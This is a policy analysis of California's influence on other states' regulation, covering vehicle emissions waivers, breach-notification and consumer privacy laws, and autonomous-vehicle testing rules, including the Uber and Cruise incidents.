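California weakened its own boldest rule. The 1990 program required 2% of each large manufacturer's sales in the state to be zero-emission vehicles by 1998, rising to 5% in 2001 and 10% in 2003. Only battery-powered cars could qualify at the time. The board expected the batteries to add about $1,350 to the price of a car. By 1994 it estimated the extra cost of an electric car at $5,000 to $10,000, and by 2000 its staff estimated about $20,000.

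In 1996 the board repealed the quotas for 1998 to 2002. Two years later it let manufacturers meet up to 60% of the 2003 quota with very clean cars that were not fully electric, and in 2001 it let certain hybrids and other advanced vehicles cover another 20%. Manufacturers and dealers still sued, and a 2003 settlement let the large manufacturers meet much of their obligation by together building about 250 fuel-cell cars by 2008.

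The retreat still benefited other states. In exchange for the 1996 repeal, seven manufacturers promised to sell low-emission cars nationwide, and that promise became part of the deal with the Northeast. The manufacturers wanted relief from the quota enough to offer cleaner gasoline cars in return, even though no other state had yet enforced it.

Copying also raised the cost of meeting the quotas in a way that it did not for exhaust limits. A manufacturer that had designed a clean engine for California could sell it in New York, but a quota in New York required it to find buyers for more electric cars there. The board recognized this problem in 2003 and let a fuel-cell car in California count toward the other participating states' quotas, and vice versa.

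The National Research Council called the electric-vehicle policy a failure. General Motors alone had spent an estimated $1 billion. But the Council also saw the episode as a reason to let one state experiment, because most of the national market avoided the cost. Its view of the technology now looks premature, and a legislature that judged the experiment in 2006 would have drawn the wrong lesson about batteries. The board and the carmakers had turned to fuel cells, which never found a mass market, while battery cars went on to sell in the millions.

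### The federal government withdraws permission

In 2019 the EPA withdrew the waiver for California's greenhouse-gas limits and electric-vehicle quotas, the first time it had revoked a waiver. It restored the waiver in 2022 under a new president. Shortly before the withdrawal, Ford, Honda, Volkswagen and BMW had agreed with California to keep cutting emissions nationwide, though somewhat more slowly than existing federal standards required. General Motors and Toyota sided with the federal government. California could therefore still influence companies while its legal power was in doubt, but only those that chose to cooperate.

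The next attempt used the Congressional Review Act, which lets the Senate repeal an agency's rule by a simple majority, while most bills need 60 votes. In 2025 EPA sent Congress the waivers for California's newest standards, including one that would have ended sales of new gasoline-only cars in 2035, and Congress repealed them. Toyota, General Motors and other carmakers had lobbied for relief, according to *US judge bars EPA effort to send California vehicle emissions rules* (Shepardson, 2026). California's lawsuit against the repeal was still pending in September 2026.

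In June 2026 EPA sent Congress four more waivers, one of them granted in 2009, covering cars, trucks, and lawn and garden equipment. California sued again, and on September 2 Judge Beryl Howell ordered EPA to restore the earlier position while the case continues. The Congressional Review Act applies to rules and generally not to orders that decide a particular request. Mindock (2026) explains in *A federal judge just suggested that EPA's Zeldin may have misled Congress* that EPA had reclassified the waivers from orders to rules.

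The older record supports California on this point. In 2006, the National Research Council noted EPA's consistent position that its waiver decisions were not rules under the federal law on agency procedure. EPA took that position long before it mattered to a vote in Congress.

Howell's order is preliminary, and the administration has appealed. Shepardson (2026) reports in *Republicans ask appeals court to overturn California EPA waiver ruling* that Senate Majority Leader John Thune and other senior Republicans asked the appeals court on November 4 to overturn the order. Repeal would also need a House vote, and they have little time before the House changes hands in January.

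In February 2026, EPA rescinded its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases from vehicles endanger public health, which was the legal basis for regulating them. It also repealed the federal greenhouse-gas standards for every model year from 2012 onward, effective April 20 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests*). Massachusetts, California and other states challenged the decision in March. The court had not ruled by November 19 (Jones, 2026, *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests*).

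When California loses a waiver, the states that copied the standard lose it too, because Section 177 covers only standards that have a waiver. One vote in Congress can therefore remove a strict standard from a dozen states at once. The eleven other states that adopted the 2035 rule cannot enforce it while the repeal stands. Howell's order also protects these states where they copied the car and truck standards in the four older waivers, for as long as it lasts.

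### How the four predictions fared

Limits on smog-forming exhaust pass the test for a ratchet. From 1966 to 2003, neither California nor the federal government loosened its numerical limits on hydrocarbons, carbon monoxide or nitrogen oxides, despite several recessions and changes of president. Cars also became cleaner, with new, properly working ones emitting 95% to 99% less per mile in 2004 than 1967 models. Greenhouse-gas standards fail the test because the federal ones ended after 14 years.

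The difference probably has more to do with the pollutants than with California. Smog harms people in the state that regulates it, and federal air-quality standards gave states a continuing duty to reduce it. A state that cuts greenhouse gases bears the cost itself but shares the benefit with the whole world, and states had no comparable federal duty to cut them.

The history of auto emissions offers little evidence for or against a race to the bottom. Federal law kept every state from adopting standards weaker than the national ones, so nobody can tell how many would have done so. Carmakers also could not escape California's rule by moving a factory, because the rule applied to cars sold in the state. Carlson argues that regulators knew too little about the costs of their rules for states to compete as efficiently as Revesz's model assumes. The board's estimates for electric cars support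 her argument.

The **California effect** was the most accurate prediction, but California's standards spread more through governments than through companies. For decades manufacturers built one car for California and another for the other 49 states. The main exception in the Council's chronology is the first generation of warning computers, which some manufacturers chose to install nationwide. In most other cases, California's standard spread because the federal government adopted something similar or other states copied it.

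California served as a laboratory for EPA, which drew on several years of experience with the state's low-emission program when it wrote Tier 2. But Massachusetts, New York and Maine had adopted the program by 1993, before California had a full year of results. They needed cleaner air to meet federal requirements and had only one stricter standard to choose from.

Congress prevented a patchwork by law, at least for cars. Some differences in enforcement remained. New York and Massachusetts announced that they would not initially enforce the fleet average, and manufacturers went to court over whether electric cars designed for California would work in a northeastern winter. The two-standard rule did not cover fuel, and states ended up with many different gasoline blends.

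### California's market or the statute?

California has about an eighth of the country's people. That was enough to keep carmakers selling there, but generally not enough to make them sell cars built to California's emissions standards everywhere. In the cost model from the previous section, companies made two versions when California acted alone.

Section 177 helped to change that because it required states that adopted stricter rules to copy California's exactly. When New York adopted California's program, it added customers for a car that already existed and made a single national version more attractive. If New York had written its own standard, manufacturers would have needed a third design, and the market for the Californian car would not have grown. The cap on the number of standards therefore spared the industry some expense and also combined the markets of all the states that wanted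 stricter rules.

In 2003, Congress let California keep its own standards for small gasoline engines but barred other states from adopting them. This also suggests that manufacturers worried more about other states copying California's standards than about California having them.

The statute would have achieved much less with a smaller state, because carmakers could have threatened to stop selling in a place like Delaware. California also had the staff to write technical rules that withstood challenges. In the mid-2000s, its state and local agencies spent about $550 million a year on air quality, compared with about $660 million for EPA's entire air program. Since only one state ever received the waiver, nobody can measure how much of the result came from California's size and how much from its legal privilege. The sequence of events suggests that California's market and expertise made strict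 standards workable, and that federal law did the most to spread them.

The National Research Council concluded that California's program had been beneficial overall, but it could not say how much the second set of standards had cost or who had paid, partly because manufacturers keep their cost data confidential. In 1993 manufacturers offered to build cleaner cars for the whole country to avoid a patchwork of state standards, which implies that the cost was substantial.

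State AI laws have no equivalent of this arrangement. A legislature that copies California's AI law can change the definitions, deadlines or penalties, and each change may create another version for companies to follow. No federal standard stops other states from requiring less. But state AI laws don't depend on a waiver, so a federal agency cannot cancel them by withdrawing one.

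## Privacy: what other states copied from California and what they left out

California also led the states on privacy, but here no federal statute made the others choose between its standard and a national one. Every state eventually copied the idea behind its 2002 data breach law. More than twenty have followed its 2018 law on how companies collect and use personal data with laws of their own, but they based them on a different text that is weaker in most respects.

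### Breach notification

California passed the first breach notification law, which requires companies to tell people when someone may have stolen their personal data. Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti (2011), in *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?*, quote one of the law's sponsors, Joe Simitian, who credited its passage to a spelling error, a page-three news story and "the intellectual quirks of a lame-duck Senator", among other accidents.

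California's breach notification law took effect in 2003, and for two years no other state had one. In early 2005 the data broker ChoicePoint warned about 35,000 Californians that criminals had obtained their records, as the law required. It told people in other states only after a public outcry. Eight more states had laws in force by the end of that year, and another nineteen followed in 2006. The last two states, Alabama and South Dakota, passed theirs in 2018.

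A company must follow the law of the state where each affected person lives, not the state where it has its offices. The laws differ in several ways:

- **Trigger:** in 2009 at least 25 states required notice whenever a company had reason to think an unauthorized person had acquired the data. Others required it only if harm seemed likely.
- **Deadline:** Florida allows 30 days, Alabama 45 and Texas 60. California had no fixed deadline for notifying consumers until January 2026, when it adopted 30 days, so on this point it followed other states.
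- **Penalty:** in 2009 the maximum fine was $10,000 in Arizona and $500,000 in Florida. Some states also let victims sue.

### Did the breach laws reduce identity theft?

Romanosky and colleagues tested this with consumer complaints to the Federal Trade Commission. They used half-yearly data for all fifty states from 2002 through 2009, a total of 800 observations. Because states adopted the laws at different times, the researchers could compare changes in identity theft where a law had taken effect with changes where none had. They accounted for lasting differences between states, national trends, income, unemployment and other kinds of fraud.

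Romanosky and colleagues estimated that the laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. In a working draft, they had estimated a reduction of 5.7% (95% confidence interval 1.7% to 9.8%), worth about $87 million a year.

They describe this as a fall in the identity theft that breaches cause, but their data covered all identity theft. Breaches accounted for at most 35% of known cases. If the laws worked only by reducing those cases, they would have had to prevent at least 17% of them. That is a large effect for letters that many people ignored. After the ChoicePoint breach, fewer than 10% of the 163,000 people affected used the free credit monitoring offered to them. Companies may have improved their security to avoid sending such letters, but the study had no direct measure of this.

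Stricter laws did no better than weaker ones in the draft, although only about ten states had laws that counted as strict. The estimate was also smaller and less certain when the researchers used thefts per 100,000 people. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (2024) still describes the effectiveness of these laws as far from settled. The evidence supports a modest benefit from having a law but does not show that stricter laws add to it.

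### How a failed Washington bill became the model

The California Consumer Privacy Act of 2018 began as a ballot initiative, which its backers withdrew when the legislature passed a similar bill. The act let people see the data a company held about them, have it deleted and stop its sale. In 2020 voters approved a measure that added a right to correct errors, protections for sensitive data and a dedicated privacy agency.

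Legislators in Washington state introduced their own privacy bill in 2019. *The State of Privacy* (2025), a report by the consumer advocacy groups EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund, describes how lobbyists for Amazon, Comcast, Microsoft and others pushed to weaken it. The bill never passed, largely because legislators disagreed about whether people should be able to sue. But an Amazon lobbyist gave a version of it to a Virginia senator, and Virginia enacted that version in 2021, about six weeks after the senator introduced it.

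Seventeen more states passed laws on the Washington pattern by June 2024. Francis (2025) reports in *Anatomy of a State Comprehensive Privacy Law* that no state has used California's act as its main model. He suggests that California's law was hard to copy because it changed so often, and that lobbying for the Washington pattern may have contributed.

The table compares privacy rules in California, Virginia and Maryland at the end of 2025. Maryland passed one of the strictest laws in 2024.

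| | California | Virginia | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent for ordinary data | Not needed, but people can stop its sale or sharing | Not needed, but people can refuse its sale and targeted advertising | As in Virginia, but no sale or targeted advertising for under-18s |
| Data minimization (limits on collection) | What people would reasonably expect, or another compatible or agreed purpose | What the company's stated purpose requires | What the requested product or service requires |
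| Sensitive data, such as religion or health | People can tell a company to limit its use | Company needs consent first | Only if strictly necessary for the requested service; no sale |
| Opt-out signals | Company must obey them | No such duty | Company must obey them |
| Right to sue | Only for data breaches | None | None |
| Enforcement | Attorney general and privacy agency | Attorney general, who must first let companies fix violations | Attorney general, who need not do so |

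Virginia's privacy law is weaker than California's overall but stricter on consent for sensitive data. For example, a prayer app that wants to sell a list of its adult users to advertisers needs their consent in Virginia, because the list reveals their religion. In California, it can generally sell the list until users object, unless the sale goes beyond what they would expect. In Maryland, it cannot sell the list at all.

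States that started from the Washington text added some Californian rules. Colorado and Connecticut adopted a broader definition of "sale", which covers trading data for something other than money. They also required companies to obey opt-out signals, which are browser settings that send every website a person visits a request not to sell their data. Twelve states had this requirement by the end of 2025. Without it, people have to opt out with each company separately.

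*Catalyzing Privacy Law* (2021), by Anupam Chander, Margot Kaminski and William McGeveran, examined proposed state bills to see whether American states were following California or the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018. In Francis's summary, it concluded that the states were responding more to California, but it came out before most of the current laws passed. The Washington text took many of its terms from the European regulation, including the standard for valid consent, but omitted the rule that companies need a legal basis for processing any personal data. California probably had more influence on states' decisions to legislate, and the European regulation had more on the wording of their laws.

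### Why industry preferred the Virginia model

Trade groups mainly argued for interoperability, meaning that companies could use much the same compliance system in every state. In 2024 the trade group TechNet told a Minnesota legislator that each new concept or changed definition could confuse consumers and significantly increase companies' costs. Industry groups also opposed provisions that would let individuals sue.

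Interoperability is a good reason for states to use the same text, but not for choosing Virginia's. Companies would have had equally uniform rules if every state had copied Maryland. But by the time Maryland acted, many states already had laws like Virginia's, so critics could accuse any stricter state of adding to the patchwork.

Industry's demands also varied by state. A lobbyist told Montana senator Daniel Zolnikov that Connecticut's version was too hard for companies to follow. Zolnikov then heard the same lobbyist tell Maryland legislators that industry would be happy with Connecticut's version, and he strengthened his bill.

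Many legislators seem to have copied Virginia without examining its results. Kentucky senator Whitney Westerfield, who had proposed a stricter bill, said everyone told him to follow Virginia but "no one could explain why". Most early laws also copied Virginia's basic threshold, under which the law applies to companies that handle the data of at least 100,000 residents. That is about 1% of Virginia's population but 3% of Iowa's, so the same number exempts more companies in the smaller state.

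### More people covered, but how much protection?

Nineteen states had comprehensive privacy laws by June 2024. None joined them in 2025, but Oklahoma, Alabama, Louisiana and Vermont passed laws in the first half of 2026. That brought the total to 23 by July, or 24 according to Codamail's *US State Privacy Laws* (2026), which includes Florida, whose law mostly covers companies with more than $1 billion in revenue. Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026) finds that the four new laws largely follow the common model. They take effect in 2027 and 2028.

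Francis estimates that California's law covers about 39 million people and the other eighteen laws passed by 2024 cover 108 million. The four states with the newest laws have a combined population of 14 to 15 million.

EPIC (the Electronic Privacy Information Center) and U.S. PIRG Education Fund have tried to measure how much protection these people get. In their first scorecard, announced in EPIC's *State Laws are Failing to Protect Privacy* (2024), nearly half of 14 laws failed and none earned an A. For the 2025 edition, they scored 19 laws out of 100. Data minimization and the right to sue were worth 14 points each, and enforcement and rulemaking powers another 22. The groups deducted points for broad exemptions and gave bonus points for certain features, including 10 for an independent privacy agency.

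California scored 69, Maryland 52 and Virginia 11. Combining the grades with 2024 census estimates shows how many people each group of laws covers:

| Grade | States | Residents |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 46 million |
| C | 5 | 27 million |
| D | 3 | 6 million |
| F | 9 | 69 million |

More people live under laws that received an F than under the two that received a B. But the grades reflect the groups' own priorities. The groups gave no points for requiring consent, so Virginia got no credit for its rule on sensitive data. They also graded the text of laws and regulations, not how well states enforce them. Texas received an F, but in 2025 its attorney general filed the first lawsuit under any of the Virginia-type laws, against the insurer Allstate and its data company Arity.

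Newer laws appear to have been stronger. The seven laws passed in 2023 averaged 17 points, and the seven passed in 2024 averaged 27, or 23 without Maryland. Even the 27-point average was far below California's score.

Nine states amended their privacy laws in 2025, after the scorecard came out. Connecticut banned companies from selling the data of anyone under 18 or targeting ads at them. Connecticut and Montana extended their laws to smaller companies and narrowed the exemption for financial firms, and Utah added a right to correct errors. California completed rules on cybersecurity audits, risk assessments and automated decisions. In 2026 states added requirements on sensitive data, data brokers and AI, according to Venable.

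### Illinois and the right to sue

Illinois passed a much stricter law on a narrower subject in 2008. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act requires companies to get written consent before they collect a fingerprint or a scan of someone's face. People can sue for $1,000 for each negligent violation, or $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one, without having to show that they lost money.

Few states followed Illinois in letting people sue over biometric data. Texas passed a biometric law in 2009 and Washington in 2017, but both left enforcement to the attorney general. Colorado borrowed several of Illinois's duties in 2024. Legislatures have sometimes passed a right to sue for particular kinds of data, as Washington did for health data in 2023, but they have been less willing to include a broad one in comprehensive privacy laws. California limits it to data breaches, and Maine legislators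 removed it from a 2024 bill that still failed.

Few states copied Illinois's law, but it still influenced companies across the country. In 2022, the facial recognition company Clearview AI settled a lawsuit under the law by agreeing to stop selling access to its face database to most private companies nationwide. Facebook paid $650 million to settle another case. The residents of one state, even a small one, can therefore change a product for everyone if the damages are high enough.

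The same damages led Illinois to soften the law. In *Cothron v. White Castle* (2023), the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a company could violate the act every time an employee scanned a finger. An employee who scanned twice a day for 250 days could claim for 500 violations, or at least $500,000. White Castle estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion in total.

The court suggested that the legislature clarify the law. In 2024 Illinois limited each person to one recovery for repeated scans by the same company, so the employee's minimum claim fell to $1,000. The duty to obtain consent and the right to sue remained, but companies risked much smaller damages for violating the law.

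### Why the federal bills failed

Congress considered two comprehensive privacy bills that would have preempted state laws and created a right to sue. One of them, the American Data Privacy and Protection Act of 2022, would have imposed strong data minimization rules, banned many discriminatory uses of data and overridden most state privacy laws. A House committee approved it 53 to 2.

Both House committee votes against the American Data Privacy and Protection Act came from California Democrats. California officials objected that the bill would stop their state from setting stricter rules, and House Speaker Nancy Pelosi, also from California, never brought it to a floor vote. Senator Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Senate committee responsible for the bill, thought its enforcement provisions were too weak.

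Only five states had passed comprehensive laws at the time. The bill would have given most Americans new rights, but it would have taken away some of California's freedom to go further. California's representatives fought to protect their state's power to regulate, as they had with cars in 1967, but this time they did not win an exception that would let the rest of the bill pass.

In 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican chair of the House committee, introduced the American Privacy Rights Act, which had many of the same provisions. House Republican leaders opposed the right to sue. The full committee never voted on the bill, and EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund attribute its failure to a dispute over the anti-discrimination rules.

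Under the two bills, companies would get a single set of rules but face private lawsuits, while privacy advocates would get stronger rights but lose stricter state laws. Neither bill kept enough supporters who would accept these trade-offs.

The think tank ITIF (2026) called the patchwork of state privacy laws unworkable in the long term and urged Congress to pass a national law. EPIC had warned a House working group not to base one on Virginia's or Connecticut's. My Privacy Blog (2026), an anonymous site, reported that Congress was debating the SECURE Data Act, which would override the state laws. Congress had still not passed a comprehensive privacy law as of June 2026, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026).

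### Testing the predictions on privacy

The California effect describes breach notification well. On comprehensive privacy, California encouraged other states to act, but most did not come near its standard. Cost is the most likely reason for the difference. A breach law costs a company money mainly when it has a breach, while a limit on collecting and selling data can reduce its revenue every day.

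Some companies voluntarily extended California's rules to customers in other states. Microsoft announced in 2019 that it would give all its American customers the main rights in California's act. Other companies had less reason to do so, because a website can cheaply offer an opt-out link only to Californians.

There is some evidence that states compete to look friendly to business, but not that they are in a full race to the bottom. In 2024 Vermont's legislature passed a bill with strong data minimization rules and a right to sue. Governor Phil Scott vetoed it, partly because he thought it would make Vermont more hostile to businesses than any other state. In 2026 he signed a privacy law that Venable groups with the common model. But companies had little to gain by moving, most states were adding protections where they had few before, and industry influenced the laws more by lobbying than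 by threatening to leave.

States mostly copied each other's laws before there was evidence of how well they worked. In 2022, Utah and Connecticut passed laws modeled on Virginia's, which had not yet taken effect. By the end of 2009, when the data in the breach study ended, 45 states had breach laws. Connecticut did later learn from experience. After six months of enforcement, its attorney general reported that the exemptions were too broad, and the legislature narrowed the one for financial firms.

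State privacy laws are less fragmented than their number suggests because they share most of the basic rights and definitions. They differ on which data are sensitive and at what age teenagers need extra protection. A company could follow the strictest version everywhere, but under Maryland's rules it would have to stop selling sensitive data altogether.

State privacy laws do not yet meet the test for a ratchet. Amendments have mostly strengthened them, and California's 2020 measure bars its legislature from weakening the state's privacy protections. But the newer laws are still far weaker than California's, and Illinois cut the damages that had made its law effective.

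## Autonomous vehicle testing: states competing for companies

Unlike a company covered by a state privacy law, a company testing self-driving cars can avoid a state's rules by testing in another state. A race to the bottom is therefore more likely to appear in vehicle testing than in auto emissions or privacy. In 2016 Uber refused to apply for a California permit and moved its test cars from there to Arizona, where one of the company's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

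### When the driver is software

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) sets federal standards for how companies design and build vehicles. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet these standards, and NHTSA can order a recall if a vehicle is unsafe. States license drivers, register vehicles, write traffic laws and require insurance.

Driverless cars blur this division because their software is part of the vehicle and also drives it. Texas law treats an engaged automated driving system as the vehicle's operator, according to the Texas Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025), but police issue any traffic ticket to the company or owner. Many NHTSA standards, by contrast, assume a human driver. Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles* describes a federal proposal to drop the brake-pedal requirement for highly automated cars.

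If a federal standard covers an aspect of a vehicle's performance, any state standard for that aspect must be identical. But NHTSA has no standard for how well software must drive, so states have had to decide what to require before a company puts an automated car on the road.

### What early state laws required

Nevada passed the first law on self-driving cars in 2011, after Google lobbied for it. California followed in 2012 and issued detailed testing rules in 2014. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, signed an executive order in 2015 telling state agencies to support testing. A 2017 Texas law barred cities and state agencies from adding their own rules.

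| | Nevada | California | Arizona | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permit to test | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Insurance | Bond of at least $1 million | $5 million | No special amount | Ordinary coverage |
| Special crash reports | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Disengagement reports | No | Yes, every year | No | No |
| Specific power to suspend testing | Yes | Yes | Not in the 2015 order | No |

A disengagement occurs when the software fails or a test driver has to take over. California published each company's count, which gave the public a rough measure of how reliable the technology was.

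Other states' laws varied too. Mallinson and colleagues sorted state vehicle laws passed from 2010 to 2023 into six subjects, including testing, insurance and data privacy, and found that only California had legislated on all six. Eighteen states had authorized testing by law. Florida exempted people operating autonomous vehicles from its ban on using a phone while driving, while California restricted their phone use.

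### Uber's move to Arizona

Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco on December 14, 2016, without a California permit. The permit cost $150, and about twenty companies already had one. Uber argued that it didn't need a permit because its cars, which a person monitored from behind the wheel, were not autonomous under California's definition.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) disagreed and revoked the registrations of Uber's 16 cars a week later. Uber trucked them to Arizona, where Ducey publicly welcomed the company and contrasted his state with California's bureaucracy. Uber obtained a California permit in March 2017 but kept a large test program in Arizona.

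On the evening of March 18, 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was 49, as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates serious transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

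1. The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle, but never as a pedestrian. Each time it changed the classification, it discarded her earlier movements and so failed to predict her path.
2. About 1.2 seconds before the impact, the software determined that a collision was imminent. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before any emergency response, to avoid braking for false alarms.
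3. The operator was looking at her phone and took the wheel too late. Uber had stopped putting a second person in its test cars a few months earlier.

Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. Volvo later ran 20 simulations of the crash with that system on, and the car avoided Herzberg in 17, according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019).

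The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's inadequate safety culture, including its poor supervision of operators and its failure to guard against their complacency. The other factors it listed were Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

Ducey's 2015 order had created a committee to oversee self-driving vehicles. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the committee met only twice. One member told investigators that the committee thought many other states' laws "stifled innovation and did not substantially increase safety". Neither the committee nor the state's transportation and public safety departments had collected any safety information from the companies.

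### Did Arizona's lax rules cause the death?

The NTSB's findings show that Arizona had set up no way to detect a badly run test program, but not that California's rules would have saved Herzberg. California required trained test drivers but did not require two people in each car, and its permit process did not examine how the software handled emergencies. Uber also held a California permit on the day of the crash, so it had met the stricter state's requirements with the same safety culture.

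Disengagement reports, which record when a driver has to take over from the software, might have helped. A few days after the crash, *The New York Times* reported that Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to average 13 miles between driver interventions. An official who saw that figure before the crash could have asked questions. But even California, which collected the reports, did so only once a year and set no minimum standard for performance.

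A single death also cannot show that one state's roads were more dangerous than another's. Uber drove far more test miles in Arizona than in California, so a fatal crash was more likely there even if the rules made no difference. The episode is better evidence that companies move to avoid rules than that lax rules cause harm.

The NTSB wanted both the federal government and the states to do more. It urged NHTSA to require a safety assessment from every company testing automated vehicles and to judge whether each company's safeguards were adequate.

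### California kept much of the industry

California has kept its self-driving car industry despite its strict rules, but it lost some business to Arizona. Waymo, which grew out of Google's self-driving car project, launched its first commercial service in Arizona in 2018. It could not charge for fully driverless rides throughout San Francisco until August 2023.

But most companies stayed. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists 36 companies with permits to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58, and six that have received permits to test without a driver. Permit holders logged more than 9 million test miles in the year to November 2025, nearly half of them driverless. By September 2025 Waymo was providing more than a million passenger trips a month in the state. Most companies valued access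 to California's engineers, investors and wealthy customers more than avoiding a permit.

An outright ban had a greater effect than paperwork, which a company can put up with to reach a large market. California did not allow automated vehicles over 10,000 pounds on its roads until April 2026, so companies developing driverless trucks went elsewhere. Aurora began commercial driverless trips between Dallas and Houston in 2025.

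### The suspension of Cruise

California could also withdraw a company's permit, a power that Arizona had not set out in its 2015 order. The DMV used this power sparingly. In 2021 it withdrew Pony.AI's permit after a driverless test car hit a road divider and a sign. NHTSA traced the crash to a rounding error in the software.

The most important case was Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. In August 2023 its cars blocked emergency crews and collided with a fire truck in San Francisco. The DMV had no formal penalty short of suspending or revoking the permit, so it persuaded Cruise to halve its fleet.

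On October 2, 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped, then dragged her 20 feet as it tried to pull over. According to the California State Assembly, officials alleged that Cruise had paused its video of the crash before the dragging. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, and two days later Cruise stopped its driverless cars nationwide, including in Arizona and Texas. Cruise never resumed driverless service, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in late 2024.

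California had no legal authority over Cruise's cars in Phoenix or Austin. Cruise stopped them to regain public trust, and a federal investigation was already adding to the pressure. Still, California's decision prompted Cruise to halt its cars nationwide, including in Texas, where state law gave agencies no specific power to order a halt. The crash also exposed a weakness in California's system, which relied on Cruise for the evidence the DMV needed to judge whether the cars were safe.

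### California and Texas in December 2026

Texas has since added state oversight. A 2025 law requires companies to get authorization before they carry passengers or goods without a human driver, and the state has enforced it since May 28, 2026. California replaced much of its rulebook on April 28, 2026. The table compares the two sets of rules.

| | California | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Before driverless commercial service | 50,000 test miles with a driver and 50,000 without, or 500,000 each for heavy vehicles, plus a documented safety case | A written statement that the vehicle meets six conditions, such as being able to obey traffic law and stop safely if the system fails |
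| Reports to the state | Crashes, miles driven, system failures and vehicles stuck in traffic, plus hard braking during testing | Ordinary crash reports |
| Emergency services | Company must answer calls within 30 seconds and clear a closed area within two minutes | Company must give the state a plan for how emergency crews should deal with its vehicles |
| Enforcement | DMV can limit fleet size, area, speed or operation in bad weather, or withdraw the permit | DMV can restrict or withdraw the authorization if serious injury has occurred or is likely |

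Authorization in Texas is closer to registration than to a safety review. Texas DMV's *Automated Vehicles Regulatory Program* explains that authorization is free and does not expire. The agency must approve any complete application and does not test the vehicle. If the agency later finds a danger to the public, it must first give the company time to fix the problem. A company that loses its authorization can request a hearing, and it automatically regains the authorization if the hearing does not take place by the deadline.

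Even so, the Texas law is a real change. The state previously had no list of who was operating driverless vehicles commercially and had barred its agencies from regulating them. A company that operates without authorization now commits a separate criminal offense for each day it does so.

California's new powers come directly from its experience with Cruise. The DMV can now order fleet reductions like the one it had to negotiate in 2023. The state also replaced disengagement reports with data on specific problems, such as vehicles stuck in traffic. During a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, and a dispatcher who called the company spent 53 minutes on hold.

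Some of the new rules are weaker in practice than they sound. For example, police can issue a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic law, but the rules set no penalty. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) calls the rules the most comprehensive in the nation, and they do require far more of companies than Texas does. Covington's *California’s New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026) notes that robotaxi companies also need permission from California's Public Utilities Commission, whose separate requirements did not change.

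California's truck rules require 500,000 test miles at each stage, but a company can drive 400,000 of them outside the state. A company can therefore do most of its testing on Texas highways, under Texas's lighter rules, and use those miles to qualify for a California permit.

### Federal crash reports and the bills in Congress

Since June 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving systems, wherever they happen. This gave Arizona and Texas crash data that they had not themselves required. By June 2026, companies had reported 218 crashes with injuries, seven of them serious, and two with deaths. They reported 927 crashes of all kinds in the latest twelve months. NHTSA created this requirement through an order that it has amended three times and could withdraw. If NHTSA withdraws the order, California's new rules require companies to keep reporting in the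 same format.

Congress has tried to write a national framework since 2017. That September the House passed the SELF DRIVE Act, which would have barred states from regulating the design, construction or performance of automated vehicles unless their rules matched federal ones. The Senate's similar bill, the AV START Act, cleared committee but stalled when several Democrats objected that it did too little for safety. Both bills died at the end of 2018. They would have limited state rules on performance even though NHTSA had no standard for driving software to replace those rules.

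A new SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026, would create a federal duty for manufacturers to develop a safety case before selling an automated vehicle (Bill Sponsor, *SELF DRIVE Act of 2026*, 2026). A safety case is a documented argument, with evidence, that the vehicle will not present an unreasonable risk. NHTSA could ask to see it but would not have to approve it before the vehicle went on sale.

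The bill's preemption clause would stop a state from doing two things:

- **Banning sales:** a state could not prohibit the sale of an automated vehicle whose manufacturer has developed a safety case.
- **Requiring reports of serious crashes:** a state could not require manufacturers to report crashes that involve, for example, a death, a trip to the hospital or an airbag deployment, unless its rule was identical to the federal one.

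States would keep their authority over traffic law, vehicle registration, inspections and insurance, and injured people could still sue. California could still revoke registrations, as it did with Uber's cars in 2016. It is less clear whether it could refuse a permit to operate on its roads, because the clause protects the sale of vehicles and does not mention permits. Oddly, the reporting ban would let a state demand a report of a minor scrape but not of a fatal crash, although the bill would give state agencies access to a federal database of serious crashes.

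A House panel advanced the bill 12 to 11 in February. Debbie Dingell, a Michigan Democrat who had sponsored it with the Ohio Republican Bob Latta, withdrew her support and voted no, according to Smart Cities Dive (2026). Brooks (2026), testifying for the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, had already objected to the bill's "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority".

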